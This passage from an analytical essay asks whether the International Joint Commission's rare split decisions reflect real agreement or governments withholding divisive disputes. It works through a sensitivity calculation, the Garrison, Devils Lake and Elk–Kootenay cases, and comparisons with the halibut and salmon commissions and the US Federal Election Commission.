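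But a determination to avoid split decisions can also make commissioners seem to agree more than they do. Commissioners who can't agree on a strong recommendation may sign a weak one, which would still count as a success on the four-signature test. The last item on Schornack and Nevin's list of procedural strengths is that "we don't have to address every problem", because governments can settle disputes themselves. This is close to Macfarlane and Clamen's view that the governments choose what to send. The two pairs differ mainly on whether that choice is part of the Commission's success or a reason to discount it.

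The commissioners' impartiality probably isn't the main reason national splits were rare. Macfarlane and Clamen describe a long period in the early Cold War when chairmen such as General A. G. L. McNaughton and Roger McWhorter put their own countries' interests first. If impartiality were the main reason, splits should have become common then. The known record contains only one for the whole Cold War, over the Waterton and Belly rivers, although Schornack and Nevin report that references peaked in the 1960s and 1970s. Joint studies or the governments' choice of questions could have kept the number down.

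### How far the rate could move

Suppose the governments kept N disputes away from the Commission, and a share p of them would have split it along national lines. If it had received them all, its rate would have been

(2 + pN) / (118 + N)

The table shows the results of this calculation for a few values. Because so many dockets are routine, the last column repeats the calculation assuming that only 40 of the 118 were contested enough to split the commissioners.

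| Unreferred disputes | Share that would have split | Rate with all 118 dockets | Rate with 40 contested dockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 50% | 8.7% | 20.0% |
| 60 | 80% | 28.1% | 50.0% |
| 60 | 0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The numbers of unreferred disputes, the shares that would have split and the figure of 40 are all assumptions. Like the earlier model with 100 disputes, the table shows only how much the answer depends on what the docket leaves out. The last row shows that the Commission's recorded rate could also be too high, as it would be if the missing disputes were easy ones that diplomats settled by letter.

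A small number of withheld disputes would change the impression. Adding eleven that were certain to split would raise the rate from 1.7 to just over 10 percent, and eleven is little more than one a decade over the near-century that Schornack and Nevin cover. A careful historian could miss that many. But someone who thinks the true rate is close to 30 percent needs to find dozens of serious disputes that never reached the Commission, not just a few famous examples.

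### Better things to count

Macfarlane and Clamen point out that no official "score card" tracks references, the resulting recommendations and whether the governments acted on them, so judgments of the Commission's success are mostly impressionistic. Schornack and Nevin had earlier proposed a similar assessment as a project for a "hungry graduate student". Such a scorecard would be useful, but it would start with references, after most of the possible filtering had happened. A test for hidden deadlock has to start earlier, with the requests, and needs four measures.

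1. The share of requests referred is the number of requests that led to a reference, divided by all the requests that either government made for one. For a body with a forced agenda, such as a fisheries commission that has to set catches every year, the share should be close to 100 percent.

2. Delay to referral is the time from the first documented request to the reference. It has to include requests that are still waiting. If governments refer three questions after one, two and four years, and leave two others waiting after fifteen and twenty, the average delay for the referred questions is about 2.3 years. The median for all five is already four years, and the two worst cases have no end date.

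3. The share diverted is the proportion of disputes within the commission's remit that went to another channel. Researchers should record separately whether that channel produced joint action, since a treaty and a decade of unanswered letters would otherwise look the same.

4. Ties among referred questions is the familiar measure, but with only contested questions in the denominator. Ties and national splits need separate columns. So do cases like Sage Creek, where the Commission may have failed to find an answer without ever dividing.

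Each measure would be more informative if researchers also graded the disputes by severity, preferably before they knew the outcomes. If governments withhold divisive questions, severe disputes should be referred less often and with longer delays than mild ones, while ties among the referred questions stay rare. If joint studies and patient commissioners explain the record, severe disputes should be referred about as often as mild ones, and the commissioners should still agree on them. If a large share of severe disputes were diverted to other channels and settled there, that would suggest successful diplomacy.

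The first two measures still miss complaints that never became a request. Researchers would have to look for these outside the diplomatic files. The search is easiest where the complaint was loud and lasted for years, as it was over the Garrison project and Devils Lake in North Dakota and pollution in the Elk and Kootenai rivers.

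## Case histories: references refused, delayed and finally made

North Dakota has plenty of water in the Missouri River but too little in most of the rest of the state, and people have wanted to move the river's water there since at least 1889. This is a problem for Canada because the rivers in the state's north and east flow into Manitoba, carrying whatever North Dakota puts in them across the border.

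This geography has produced three disputes. The two governments referred the first to the IJC and chose not to refer the other two. In a fourth dispute, over coal mines in British Columbia, Canada is the upstream country, and its government was the one that held back from a referral.

### Garrison: the governments refer a hard question

In 1965 the US Congress authorized the Garrison Diversion Unit, a system of canals and streams that would carry Missouri River water to farms in eastern and northern North Dakota. Some of the water would drain off the fields into the Red River and on into Manitoba. The Missouri and the rivers that flow into Hudson Bay had been separate for thousands of years, and Manitoba feared that the water would bring in foreign fish, parasites and diseases, along with salts and pesticides from the farms.

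Brandson and Olson (2019) rely partly on their memories in *The International Joint Commission and Mid-continent Water Issues*. Norman Brandson was a senior official in Manitoba, and Allen Olson held elected office in North Dakota. By their account, the two governments were discussing the problem in 1970 but agreed on a joint reference only in 1975, when construction was well under way. The governments gave the Commission one year. Expert teams from Manitoba, Minnesota and North Dakota worked from existing data, and the Commission held eight public hearings.

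In 1977 the commissioners recommended that the United States not build the parts of the project that would carry water into the Red River basin, at least for the time being. They also wanted the two countries to negotiate water-quality agreements for the Red and Souris rivers. One Canadian commissioner filed a separate opinion on the agreements, asking for objectives on every tributary that crosses the border. The Commission's record contains one reference, one report and a partial dissent, with no split along national lines.

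This case is evidence against the idea that governments send the Commission only questions on which they expect it to agree. The US government was backing the project, builders had finished some of it, and the benefits fell on one side of the border and the risks on the other. The American commissioners still joined the Canadians in recommending that a large part of the project stop, and both governments accepted the outcome. Brandson and Olson call the consensus remarkable. The case shows that a severe dispute can reach the commissioners and end in agreement, though one case can't show that they always set nationality aside.

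The agreement was narrower than it looks. The commissioners said that construction could resume "if and when" both governments agreed either that a method of keeping foreign species out had been proven or that the risk no longer mattered. But the two countries disagreed about how much treatment the water needed. They set up a consultative group of senior officials in 1981 and a technical committee in 1983, and by 1999 they were at an impasse over filtration and treatment. That impasse can reasonably be called a hidden deadlock, although it grew out of a case that the IJC's record counts as an agreement.

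Congress revived the Garrison plan in smaller forms in 1986 and 2000, mainly to supply towns instead of farms. North Dakota had strongly disagreed with the 1977 result, and when Brandson and Olson wrote, it adamantly opposed another reference. The state avoided the commissioners because they had shown that they could agree against it; if they had tied in 1977, it would have had little reason to fear them.

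### Devils Lake: each country declines once

Devils Lake, in northeastern North Dakota, has no natural outlet and has not overflowed for about a thousand years. In the wet years from 1993 to 2010 it rose 29 feet, flooding roads and tens of thousands of acres of farmland. The state wanted to drain some of the water into the Sheyenne River, which flows into the Red River and on to Lake Winnipeg in Manitoba. Manitoba worried about the lake's salts and sulphates, and about what might have arrived with the fish people had stocked there.

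In 2002 the US State Department offered Canada a joint reference to the International Joint Commission, and Canada declined. Bruce Levy, who directed US relations at Canada's foreign ministry, defended that answer in testimony printed in the Standing Senate Committee on Energy, the Environment and Natural Resources' *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee* (2005). He said the offer concerned a different, federal project that the US Army Corps of Engineers was still assessing. By custom the two countries let domestic reviews finish before they go to the Commission. He also thought the Americans hoped the Commission would "almost design the project for them". Canada had therefore called the request premature, which Levy insisted was not a refusal.

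Brandson and Olson remember the offer a little differently. They say there was only a concept in 2002, not a specific project, and that Canada declined "properly but in retrospect unwisely". Levy was defending his own ministry, so he had a reason to stress the difference between the two projects. But both accounts include the word "premature", and they agree that in 2003 the state designed a smaller outlet of its own and began to build it.

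In April 2004, Canada itself asked the United States for a reference, according to the Government of Canada's *Statement to the IJC*, which Canadian officials delivered a year later. Manitoba's premier publicly promised to respect the Commission's findings. The State Department answered that it had already offered a reference and that Canada's refusal was final.

That was the official reason. Levy told the Standing Senate Committee that American officials had privately given another, which was that nobody in Washington was willing to confront North Dakota's two senators, who had blocked appointments over related questions before. The state believed that Canada only wanted delay, and its governor often said that an average reference took eight and a half years. Levy replied that recent ones had taken a year or less, and that both chairs of the IJC had told him they could complete this one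 within a year.

Anyone counting refusals would code this case differently depending on which account they read. It looks like confusion over procedure in the diplomatic correspondence, with each country refusing once, but Levy's testimony makes it look like agenda control by a state that had lost before and expected to lose again. Levy was on the frustrated side, but Brandson and Olson, one of whom came from North Dakota politics, also describe the state lobbying intensely to keep the Commission out.

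Consent should be easiest to get early in a dispute. The United States was willing to consent in 2002, partly because, as Levy recalled, US law then required the federal project to go before the IJC. (He thought the state's senators had since led a campaign to remove the requirement.) But in 2002 the commissioners had little to examine, and Canada didn't want them to judge a project that might still change. By 2004 there was a real outlet to examine, but the United States no longer consented. There can be little time between a dispute becoming definite enough to refer and it becoming too late to refer.

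Canada and the United States might also have traded references. Senator Baucus of Montana wanted one on mines proposed in British Columbia's Flathead valley, where Canada was upstream. The chairman of the Canadian committee asked Levy whether his government had suggested sending both disputes to the IJC. Levy said it had warned Baucus that his case would look weak if the United States refused a reference on Devils Lake, but that the domestic politics of a trade would be difficult in both countries. A trade would have helped Montana and Manitoba at the expense of North Dakota and British Columbia. National governments may come out ahead across several rivers, but Montana's gain would not have compensated North Dakota for its loss.

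#### A right to refer, and no duty to use it

Canada could have sent the question to the Commission by itself. Asked about this, Levy said only that references were traditionally joint. In March 2006, Friends of the Earth, a group from the Sheyenne valley and four individuals tried to force a reference by filing a complaint with the environmental commission set up by Canada, Mexico and the United States alongside their trade agreement. They argued that the Boundary Waters Treaty obliged Canada and the United States to refer the dispute, either jointly or alone.

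That June, the secretariat of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation rejected the complaint in its *Determination in accordance with Article 14(1)* (2006). It read the treaty's "shall be referred" as applying only after a government decides first that a matter of difference exists and then that it wants a referral. The treaty compels neither decision, so even proof that the outlet was polluting Canadian water would not by itself have triggered a duty to refer.

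The secretariat was deciding only whether it could examine the complaint, so its reading doesn't bind the two governments. It is still useful because it means people living with a cross-border problem have no obvious way to make their own government use the right it holds.

#### The White House talks

By mid-2005 the dispute had moved to the Council on Environmental Quality, the president's environmental office. North Dakota and Manitoba led the talks as far as possible, with support from the two national governments. Brandson and Olson say the American side made clear from the start that the outlet would go ahead whatever happened, so the negotiators could only discuss how to limit the damage.

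On 5 August 2005 the two countries issued a joint news release calling the result "a triumph for diplomacy". North Dakota would install a rock and gravel filter before it opened the outlet, and the two countries would cooperate on something more advanced. The state also said it had no current intention of bringing Missouri water into Devils Lake. The IJC managed a survey for foreign species, and its Red River board was to write a strategy for handling the risks, but the governments did not refer the outlet itself to the IJC.

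In its first spring the filter let several small fish through, and nobody installed the better filter. North Dakota raised the outlet's capacity from 100 to 250 cubic feet per second without consulting Canada. (Brandson and Olson date the increase to several months after the talks, but the state approval they cite is from October 2009.) A second outlet added 350, bringing the total to six times what the negotiators had discussed. When Manitoba objected, a State Department official replied that there had been no agreement, only a news release.

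The August terms look like what a downstream party can get when it has no way to stop the project. They were probably not a settlement in anticipation of what the Commission would have recommended. The Army Corps had proposed a sand filter, erosion protection and channels around fish spawning grounds for its own version, and John Carey of Canada's environment ministry told the Standing Senate Committee that the state's design contained none of these. The August terms added a gravel filter.

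The disaster that Manitoba feared had not happened by 2019. The IJC's survey detected no parasites or pathogens in the lake that would harm Manitoba's waters. Canada also came to treat the matter as less urgent, and samples from the survey sat in one of its federal laboratories for two years. The outlet may have been a reasonable risk. But the two governments never jointly decided whether North Dakota should build it or how big it should be. They didn't refer those questions to the IJC either, so the commissioners had no opportunity to deadlock over them.

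### Northwest Area Water Supply: Manitoba goes to court

A smaller piece of the old Garrison plan, which became the Northwest Area Water Supply Project, would pipe Missouri water to the city of Minot and nearby towns with poor groundwater. Brandson and Olson mention no request from either government for a reference on it, so there was apparently none to refuse.

The governments' technical committee, created after Garrison, reached its impasse over this project and others. In 2001 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge, finalized a design without the water treatment that the committee's Canadian members had recommended. The secretary of state then declared, without consulting Canada, that the project complied with the Boundary Waters Treaty. The Bureau rejected appeals from Canada and Manitoba, and builders completed the first phase in 2002.

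That October Manitoba sued in a federal court in Washington. It relied on a US domestic law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects and consider alternatives. The Canadian government and several American conservation groups filed briefs in support.

In 2005 Judge Collyer found the Bureau's study deficient and barred further construction on any part of the project that would carry Missouri water across the divide. The Bureau produced a new study, and in 2010 she ruled against the Bureau again. A 2017 decision cleared the project, subject to appeals, and Manitoba and the Bureau then settled. Manitoba gave up further legal action, and the Bureau agreed to treat the water at its source and at Minot and to give Manitoba an advisory role in running the system.

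Manitoba needed nobody's consent to sue, and after the 2005 injunction the pipeline would no longer go ahead by default. The court could not decide how much treatment was enough, because the act requires agencies to study a project but doesn't allow judges to approve or forbid it. Still, after about fifteen years the case ended in joint action on terms much closer to Canada's than the original design was. The case was therefore a diversion that eventually worked, though slowly and at great expense.

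Brandson and Olson have little doubt that the towns would have had their water at least a decade sooner if the governments had asked the IJC at the outset. That may be optimistic, because when the Commission considered water transfers from the Missouri in 1977, it left the governments to agree on treatment, and they failed to do so for more than twenty years. A second reference would have helped only if the commissioners had been willing to specify the treatment themselves.

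### Elk–Kootenay: eleven years to a reference

The Elk River flows past several large coal mines in southeastern British Columbia. It drains into Lake Koocanusa, a reservoir that straddles the border, and the water continues through Montana and Idaho in the Kootenai River (Kootenay in Canada). Rain and snowmelt wash selenium out of the mines' waste rock, and selenium levels in the Elk have been rising since the 1990s. Selenium causes deformities in fish and prevents them from reproducing.

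In October 2012 the Ktunaxa Nation, an Indigenous people whose territory lies on both sides of the border, wrote to the US secretary of state and Canada's foreign minister asking them to refer the problem to the IJC. British Columbia and Teck Resources, which then owned the mines, lobbied federal officials against an inquiry, according to internal records that the Ktunaxa obtained and The Narwhal reported on. The mines were a major employer and a large part of the provincial economy. They kept growing in the meantime, and Erin Sexton, a biologist at the University of Montana, told The Narwhal in 2018 that Teck had received permits for four of its five planned expansions.

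British Columbia had also been through a reference like the one on Garrison. Lana Pollack and Rich Moy, two of the American commissioners, described it in a June 2018 letter to the State Department on International Joint Commission (2018) letterhead. In 1985 the two governments referred a proposed coal mine in the Flathead valley, six miles north of Montana, to the Commission. More than fifty scientists from both countries assessed the mine, and in 1988 the Commission recommended against approval until its effects could be reduced to the satisfaction of both governments. Canada and British Columbia didn't accept the recommendation. According to Pollack and Moy, the province has opposed references on mining ever since because it knows that mines cannot meet the treaty's ban on harmful pollution.

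That is an opponent's account of the province's motives, and its second half is hard to verify. But Levy, a Canadian official, had told the Standing Senate Committee in 2005 that British Columbia "dearly would not want" a reference on the Flathead.

#### The selenium report

The main purpose of the 2018 letter was to report a quarrel inside the Commission. Even without a reference, commissioners can ask their standing board of health advisers for a study. In 2012 the American commissioners proposed one on selenium and human health, and the Canadians supported it. Six years later there were two versions of the report. The Canadians preferred an earlier text that said less about the Elk and Kootenai. The Americans wanted recent data from Teck and from Canada's environment ministry, and refused to endorse a report without it. Pollack and Moy wrote that the Commission had been unable to reach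 "a majority or consensus decision".

Sources disagree on whether two or three Canadians refused, but two is more likely. Pollack and Moy gave no number. The Flathead Beacon, a Montana newspaper, reported three. The Narwhal also reported three, but then named "the two Canadians on the commission", Gordon Walker and Richard Morgan. *Americans say Canadians delaying damning report on B.C. toxins in transboundary river*, a news story carried by iNFOnews, reported two and treated them as the only Canadian members. Canada has three seats, and a reporter could easily have assumed that all three were full.

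If only two Canadians and two Americans were sitting, the Commission's four-vote minimum gave each of them a veto. This fits a Commission spokeswoman's statement to reporters that the report would go to neither government until all the commissioners agreed.

By any ordinary standard the commissioners had divided along national lines. Pollack and Moy sent their own government the version they favoured, which is close to what the treaty prescribes after an even split. But nobody had referred the question, so there was no docket, and the spokeswoman described the commissioners as still deliberating. A researcher going through the Commission's dockets would find no record of the tie. The disagreement is public only because two commissioners described it in a letter that reached the newspapers. Neither government stepped in. A State Department official said there were "no plans to weigh in" (Lavoie,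 2018, *Canada, US Governments Watching, But Not Intervening, in Coal Mine Pollution Controversy*), and both governments urged the commissioners to resolve the matter themselves.

This episode is also some evidence against the view that joint fact-finding keeps the commissioners together. With a single advisory board and six years to work, they still disagreed about which facts to include. The comparison isn't exact, because an advisers' report involves less work than a full reference with its own study board and public hearings.

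#### A refusal by email

Negotiations over a reference seemed to be going well in early 2022. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, told the Ktunaxa that it was drafting a concept paper. It showed the draft to British Columbia but not to the Ktunaxa. Then in late April its staff told them by email that Canada had rejected the proposal. In their reply of 6 May, which Scott quotes in *Canada Rejects Proposal for Federal Intervention on Polluted Transboundary Watershed*, the Ktunaxa called the decision "a slap in the face".

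Canada soon backed away from its rejection. Scott reports in *Canada Walks Back Position on IJC Reference for Kootenai Coal Mine Contamination* that a ministry spokesperson said the country "has not rejected the possibility of a reference", and that officials blamed a staff member's miscommunication. Heidi Gravelle, a Ktunaxa chief, pointed out that the Ktunaxa had the rejection in writing. Canada gave no public reason for it, but British Columbia's access to the draft suggests that the pressure came from the province.

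All six commissioners wrote to Prime Minister Trudeau and President Biden on 13 May 2022, between the refusal and the retreat (International Joint Commission, 2022). They warned that selenium contamination was getting worse, with "no significant binational cooperation" to deal with it. They had heard that the United States was considering a reference of its own, and said they "would accept and act on such a reference" but thought a joint one would be better for everyone.

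Three of the six were Canadians, offering to investigate Canadian mines at the request of the United States alone, weeks after their own government had rejected the idea. That is good evidence of independence. It also fits the prediction that the commissioners' behaviour should change with the people in the seats, since none of the four commissioners named in the 2018 dispute signed the 2022 letter. But the question was also different, because the commissioners had to agree on findings in 2018, whereas in 2022 they had to agree only that the Commission should have the case. A reference brings any commission work and standing, so Americans and Canadians could both want one and still disagree over the results.

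#### The reference and the draft report

In March 2023 Trudeau and Biden promised an agreement in principle on the pollution by that summer. British Columbia now said it would accept the IJC as a "neutral convener", provided that it didn't repeat scientific work the province was already doing. The two governments made a joint reference only on 8 March 2024, based on a proposal they had developed with the Ktunaxa. According to the International Joint Commission's *Reference*, they asked for a study board to compile existing knowledge about the pollution, and for help setting up a separate body to write an action plan. The White House's *U.S. and Canadian Governments take key step with Ktunaxa Nation* presented the reference as delivering on the leaders' promise.

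The delay was eleven years and five months, counting from the first Ktunaxa letter. Counting only from a national government's request for a reference would leave out most of that time, because the United States was still discussing the idea in May 2022. Requests from Indigenous nations, states and provinces therefore belong in any count of delays, even though none of them can make a reference.

*Watershed Study Board draft final report postponed* (Cobb, 2026) describes the study board's task as gathering and analysing existing data. British Columbia had asked for something similar. Nobody has shown that the province's conditions produced this wording, but one would expect such wording if a reluctant party consented in exchange for narrower terms.

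The board published its draft on 30 November 2026, two months late. It identified 27 pollutants downstream of the mines, including nitrate, lead and copper, and called coal mining a significant source of the pollution. Selenium exceeded water-quality limits most often and by the most. At four sites on the American side of Lake Koocanusa, 88 percent of selenium readings from 2019 to 2024 were above Montana's limit (Owen, 2026, *Joint Canada-U.S. report outlines mining pollution in Elk Valley, Kootenay watershed*). The board judged the risk to human health to be low, with significant gaps in the data.

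Elk Valley Resources, which now runs the mines, says selenium downstream has fallen to the levels of about a decade ago. The board saw preliminary signs of improvement in the Elk River but no statistically significant trend. It estimated that only about 30 percent of the contaminated water passes through treatment plants (Labbé 2026, *What the International Joint Commission's draft report reveals about B.C. coal mines*).

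The board could not fully assess how well the treatment works, because most of the monitoring data comes from the mines and most of that is not public. The board collected no measurements of its own and relied mostly on those of the company under investigation. Its draft recommends an independent science board and better data sharing.

We do not yet know whether the commissioners agree, because the draft is the study board's work. The board is taking public comments until 8 January (My Nelson Now, *Elk-Kootenay pollution study's draft report coming Nov. 30*, 2026) and has until 5 February 2027 to send the Commission a final version. The commissioners must then decide what to recommend on the subject that divided their predecessors in 2018.

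### What four conflicts can establish

North Dakota resisted a reference on Devils Lake after losing over Garrison, and British Columbia resisted one on the Elk Valley after losing over the Flathead. A tied commission would have suited both, because it would have left the outlet and the mines alone. The risk for them was that the commissioners would again agree against them.

The hidden-deadlock argument is that governments keep severe disputes away from the Commission and that those disputes would have split it. These cases support the first claim much better than the second. The commissioners agreed on Garrison, which is the closest guide to how they might have handled Devils Lake because it involved the same state, the same river and the same worry about foreign species. The IJC's low tie rate could therefore accurately reflect how readily its members agree and still be very weak evidence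 of whether two governments can get a dispute decided. The selenium report is the exception, because the commissioners divided on it.

In the spring of 1997, the Red River put most of Grand Forks, North Dakota, under water and came close to flooding Winnipeg. In this case the two governments sent a reference almost immediately, and the Commission delivered an interim report by the end of the year. Brandson and Olson credit its work with securing the money to enlarge the floodway around Winnipeg. North Dakota and Manitoba were the main parties, as they were over Devils Lake a few years later, but in 1997 the flood had harmed both. So the state's hostility to references depended on what it stood to lose from one. An emergency also speeds everything up, which may account for some of the difference.

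The four cases can't show how common any of this is. Even if Devils Lake and the Northwest project would both have split the commissioners, and the selenium dispute also counts as a split, adding these three to the two known splits in 118 dockets gives only five in 121, or about 4 percent.

These four cases are also easy to find because somebody downstream complained for years, went to court or leaked a letter. Disputes that diplomats settled with a single exchange of notes and complaints that people dropped after one refusal leave few traces.

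## Comparison: equal-seat bodies that cannot choose their questions

Canada and the United States also share two equal-seat commissions for fish. The fishing season comes every year, so neither government can keep the main question from these commissions by declining to refer it. If the IJC rarely ties because governments withhold contentious questions, the fish commissions should fail to agree more often than the IJC does.

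The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) is a harder test because two rival parties share its six seats and most of its cases begin with outside complaints.

### Halibut: a new limit every year

The International Pacific Halibut Commission sets catch limits for a fishery that runs from California to Alaska. Canada and the United States each have three commissioners, and new limits need support from both sides. If the two sides can't agree, last year's limits stay in place unless the governments impose stricter ones, as the commission's *Revised Pacific Halibut Catch Limits for 2018* (2018) explains.

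In January 2018, the Canadian and American members of the International Pacific Halibut Commission could not agree on catch limits. According to the commission's *Report of the 94th Session of the IPHC Annual Meeting (AM094)* (2018), both countries wanted smaller catches than in 2017 but disagreed about how much smaller, and where. Canada offered to reduce catches off British Columbia by 15 percent and objected that the United States planned to reduce its own by only 7 percent. The American commissioners answered that surveys found just 11.3 percent of the spawning stock off British Columbia, where Canada wanted to take 20 percent of the catch. The Americans suggested setting almost every limit halfway between the 2017 figure and the one that matched the commission's target for fishing pressure, but Canada wanted deeper cuts in parts of Alaska.

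The meeting's report includes a statement from each side on the limits but records no vote. The two countries' separate proposals totaled 37.2 million pounds, about a fifth more than the target would have allowed. The commission estimated a 93 percent chance that the stock would decline further at that level. National Fisherman quoted the chairman, Jim Balsiger, calling this "an awkward place to be". In March the commission announced revised limits for the year.

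An advisory board of people with a stake in the fishery had split even more sharply by country. Its Canadian members voted 31 to 0 for a limit of 7.25 million pounds off British Columbia, and its American members voted 44 to 0 against it, with three abstentions.

Failures like this are very rare. Homer News' *US, Canada split on halibut quotas* (2018) reports that the two sides had failed to agree only once before in 94 years. They agreed again the next year, and SeafoodSource's *International Pacific Halibut Commission sets US, Canadian catch limits for 2019* (2019) dates the earlier failure to nearly a century ago. Two failures in 95 annual meetings is a rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 1.7 percent of the IJC's dockets. If the commission had to set limits in only 80 of those years, the rate would be 2.5 percent. With so few failures, either commission's underlying rate could plausibly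 be anything from well under 1 percent to 6 or 7 percent, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

This counts against the idea that filtering is the main reason the IJC avoids ties. The halibut commissioners come from the same two countries, can't avoid the question, and have to divide something both sides want. They also start from one staff survey and one stock assessment, much as the IJC's commissioners start from a joint study, so the comparison is fairer than most. It supports Legault's explanation, that shared facts and patient procedure prevent ties, fairly well.

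The commissioners have to set catch limits each year, though, and they can do that without settling how to divide the stock. For years Canada had rejected the staff's method of dividing it, and the limits adopted off British Columbia had never matched that method's results. The American commissioners complained that Canada's limits had exceeded the recommended levels by a total of 11 million pounds over seven years. So in some of the years that count as agreements, the two countries may have avoided settling their dispute by allowing a larger catch than the staff advised. That is harder to do when the stock is shrinking, which may be why the arrangement failed in 2018.

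### Salmon: two votes and several vetoes

Salmon cause more trouble because they hatch in one country's rivers and are often caught by the other country's fishers. Under the Pacific Salmon Commission's *Treaty Between the Government of Canada and the Government of the United States*, each country appoints up to four commissioners. They vote as two national sections with one vote each, and both sections have to approve any decision. A lone American can't break a tie by siding with the Canadians, as one could at the IJC, so every disagreement that reaches a vote is between the two countries.

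Each year the country where the salmon originate sends the commission its forecast of the run and the catch it thinks the stock can bear. Panels from both countries then advise on the next year's fishing rules, and the commission recommends "fishery regimes" to the two governments. Either government can also, on its own, send a dispute over catch estimates to a technical board. The article that sets out this cycle has no fallback limit for years when the two countries' sections disagree. A country whose boats catch a lot of the other's salmon may not mind going without a regime.

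The American section can also deadlock internally. It has four members but only three votes, according to *The U.S.-Canada Pacific Salmon Treaty*, an account by CRITFC, an intertribal fish commission on the Columbia River. US law, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets the section decide only when nobody dissents, and for some northern fisheries it requires the vote of the commissioner chosen from a list submitted by Alaska's governor. One state's representative can therefore block the section, and with it the whole commission. To outsiders, this would look like a deadlock between Canada and the United States, even if the dispute was between Alaska and Washington State.

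For several seasons in the 1990s, the two countries failed to agree on a full set of new regimes. An agreement of 30 June 1999 ended the dispute, and its attachments are still part of the treaty text.

The failure rate depends on whether one counts seasons or disputes. Suppose, for illustration, that the breakdown spoiled five of the 41 seasons from 1985 to 2025. The failure rate would be 12 percent, several times the IJC's. But those five seasons were hardly independent of each other, and a count of disputes would give one long dispute in four decades. By either count, the salmon commission fits the prediction better than the halibut commission does. The two commissions have the same governments and much the same calendar, so something else must explain the difference, such as the extra vetoes, the missing fallback or differences between the fish.

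### Elections: complaints from outside

Congress created the FEC in 1974 to enforce campaign finance law. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and most decisions need four votes, so three Democrats and three Republicans can block each other. Anyone can file a sworn complaint, and the agency has to respond.

Franz (2012), in *The Devil We Know?*, studied 747 closed cases, most of them about the elections of 1996 to 2004. The FEC started about a quarter of them, and individuals, parties, candidates and advocacy groups started most of the rest. Staff had screened out the weakest complaints since 1993, and from 2000 two separate programmes handled minor violations. Both changes meant that the cases reaching the commissioners were harder than the average complaint, the reverse of the filtering suspected at the IJC.

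Even so, the commissioners rarely tied. Of the 1,342 votes taken with six commissioners in office, 32 (2.4 percent) ended three to three. Only 19 (1.4 percent) split along party lines, less than half the rate expected if each commissioner had voted by coin toss. The votes that failed did, however, fall in sensitive cases. Thirty-eight cases (about 5 percent) had at least one failed vote, and 32 of those involved federal candidates, including 14 that involved presidential candidates.

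Twice in this period a vacancy left the FEC with five members, while the law still required four votes for a decision. Neither side reached four in 4.3 percent of the 138 votes taken with five members, compared with 3.3 percent of those taken with six. An odd number of members doesn't prevent stalemate if the number of votes required stays the same.

Later counts are much higher, although they don't all measure the same thing. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* covers the year to June 2009 and counts deadlocks that essentially halted action on a case. Ravel's *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017) counts every substantive vote with fewer than four commissioners in favour. Ravel was a commissioner and a fierce critic of three Republican colleagues. The other two counts come from Republican commissioners. Hunter's *Statement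 of Chair Caroline C. Hunter on CREW's Motion* and Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor's *Supplemental Responses* count a vote as split only if neither side reached four.

| Count | Cases | At least one failed vote | Ended by deadlock, or split on every substantive vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franz | Mostly 1996–2004 elections | 5.1% | – |
| Ravel | Closed in 2006 | 4.2% | 0% |
| Congressional Research Service | Closed July 2008–June 2009 | – | about 13% |
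| Ravel | Closed in 2016 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Hunter | Closed January 2012–March 2019 | 32.1% | 10.0% |
| Cooksey and colleagues | Closed April 2019–April 2023 | 46.7% | 10.3% |

The last column is the nearest equivalent to an IJC docket that ends in a split. It varies a good deal from year to year. In Hunter's figures, it was 1.9 percent in 2012 and 14.3 percent in 2015.

The number of deadlocks is easier to inflate. Cooksey and colleagues point out that commissioners often propose a motion they expect to lose, to test support or put their own position on record. In one case the first motion failed by one vote to five, and the commissioners then agreed unanimously in several votes that led to a substantial fine. That first vote counts as a deadlock if the term covers every motion with fewer than four votes in favour.

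Hunter's 32.1 percent also depends on which cases are counted. It rises to 50.6 percent if one leaves out the cases that commissioners settled without a closed-door meeting, nearly all of which were unanimous.

Hunter and Ravel also read the same compromises differently. In more than fifty of Hunter's cases, the commissioners split over the size of a fine and later agreed on a lower one, which Hunter presents as evidence of consensus. Ravel describes a bloc that uses deadlock, or the threat of it, to weaken the outcome. Some IJC agreements may have been weakened in the same way.

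#### What changed after 2006

The FEC's number of seats, its four-vote threshold and the right to complain to it were the same in 2016 as in 2006, but the share of its substantive votes that deadlocked rose from 2.9 to 30 percent. A study of votes from 1990 to 2018 also found that deadlocks had increased since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission Nomination Background* (2022). The study covered enforcement cases as well as advisory opinions, in which the FEC tells a campaign or group whether something it plans to do is legal.

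A forced agenda can't explain a change in the deadlock rate that happened while the agenda rule stayed the same. Ravel blamed the three Republicans' opposition to campaign finance law, citing an NBC News analysis in which they voted as a bloc 98 percent of the time on whether to investigate, compared with 87 percent for the other three commissioners. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* also gave the commissioners more to argue about on secret campaign spending, but the rate had already jumped by mid-2009.

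Who held the seats seems to have mattered most. By 2024 one Democrat was voting with the three Republicans and the commission had "suddenly come unstuck", according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024).

Defenders of the deadlocks argue that the agency's structure is meant to require consensus, and the Congressional Research Service notes that commissioners still reach it in most votes. If a rule exists to stop one party from prosecuting the other, some tied votes show that it is working.

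#### Three hundred cases and no ties

The FEC also has no tied votes when it has too few commissioners to vote. It had a quorum for only about six weeks of 2020. Cases with a split vote fell from 72 in the last nine months of 2019 to eight in 2020, a drop that would look like progress if only ties were counted.

A much longer lapse began on 30 April 2025, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Without four members, the commission can't hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law (Garrett 2025, in a briefing for Congress). Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports more than 300 enforcement matters waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. President Trump had fired one Democratic commissioner, and several Republicans had resigned. Trump named no replacements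 until February 2026.

The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on 7 December 2026. Their confirmation would give the FEC two members from each party, and since it needs four votes to act, each member would have a veto. Complainants can force a case onto the docket, but they can't make a president and a Senate fill the seats. The waiting cases don't count as deadlocks, so the tie rate gives no information about them. Many may not be contested, so it would be wrong to call them all hidden deadlocks.

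### How much the agenda rule can explain

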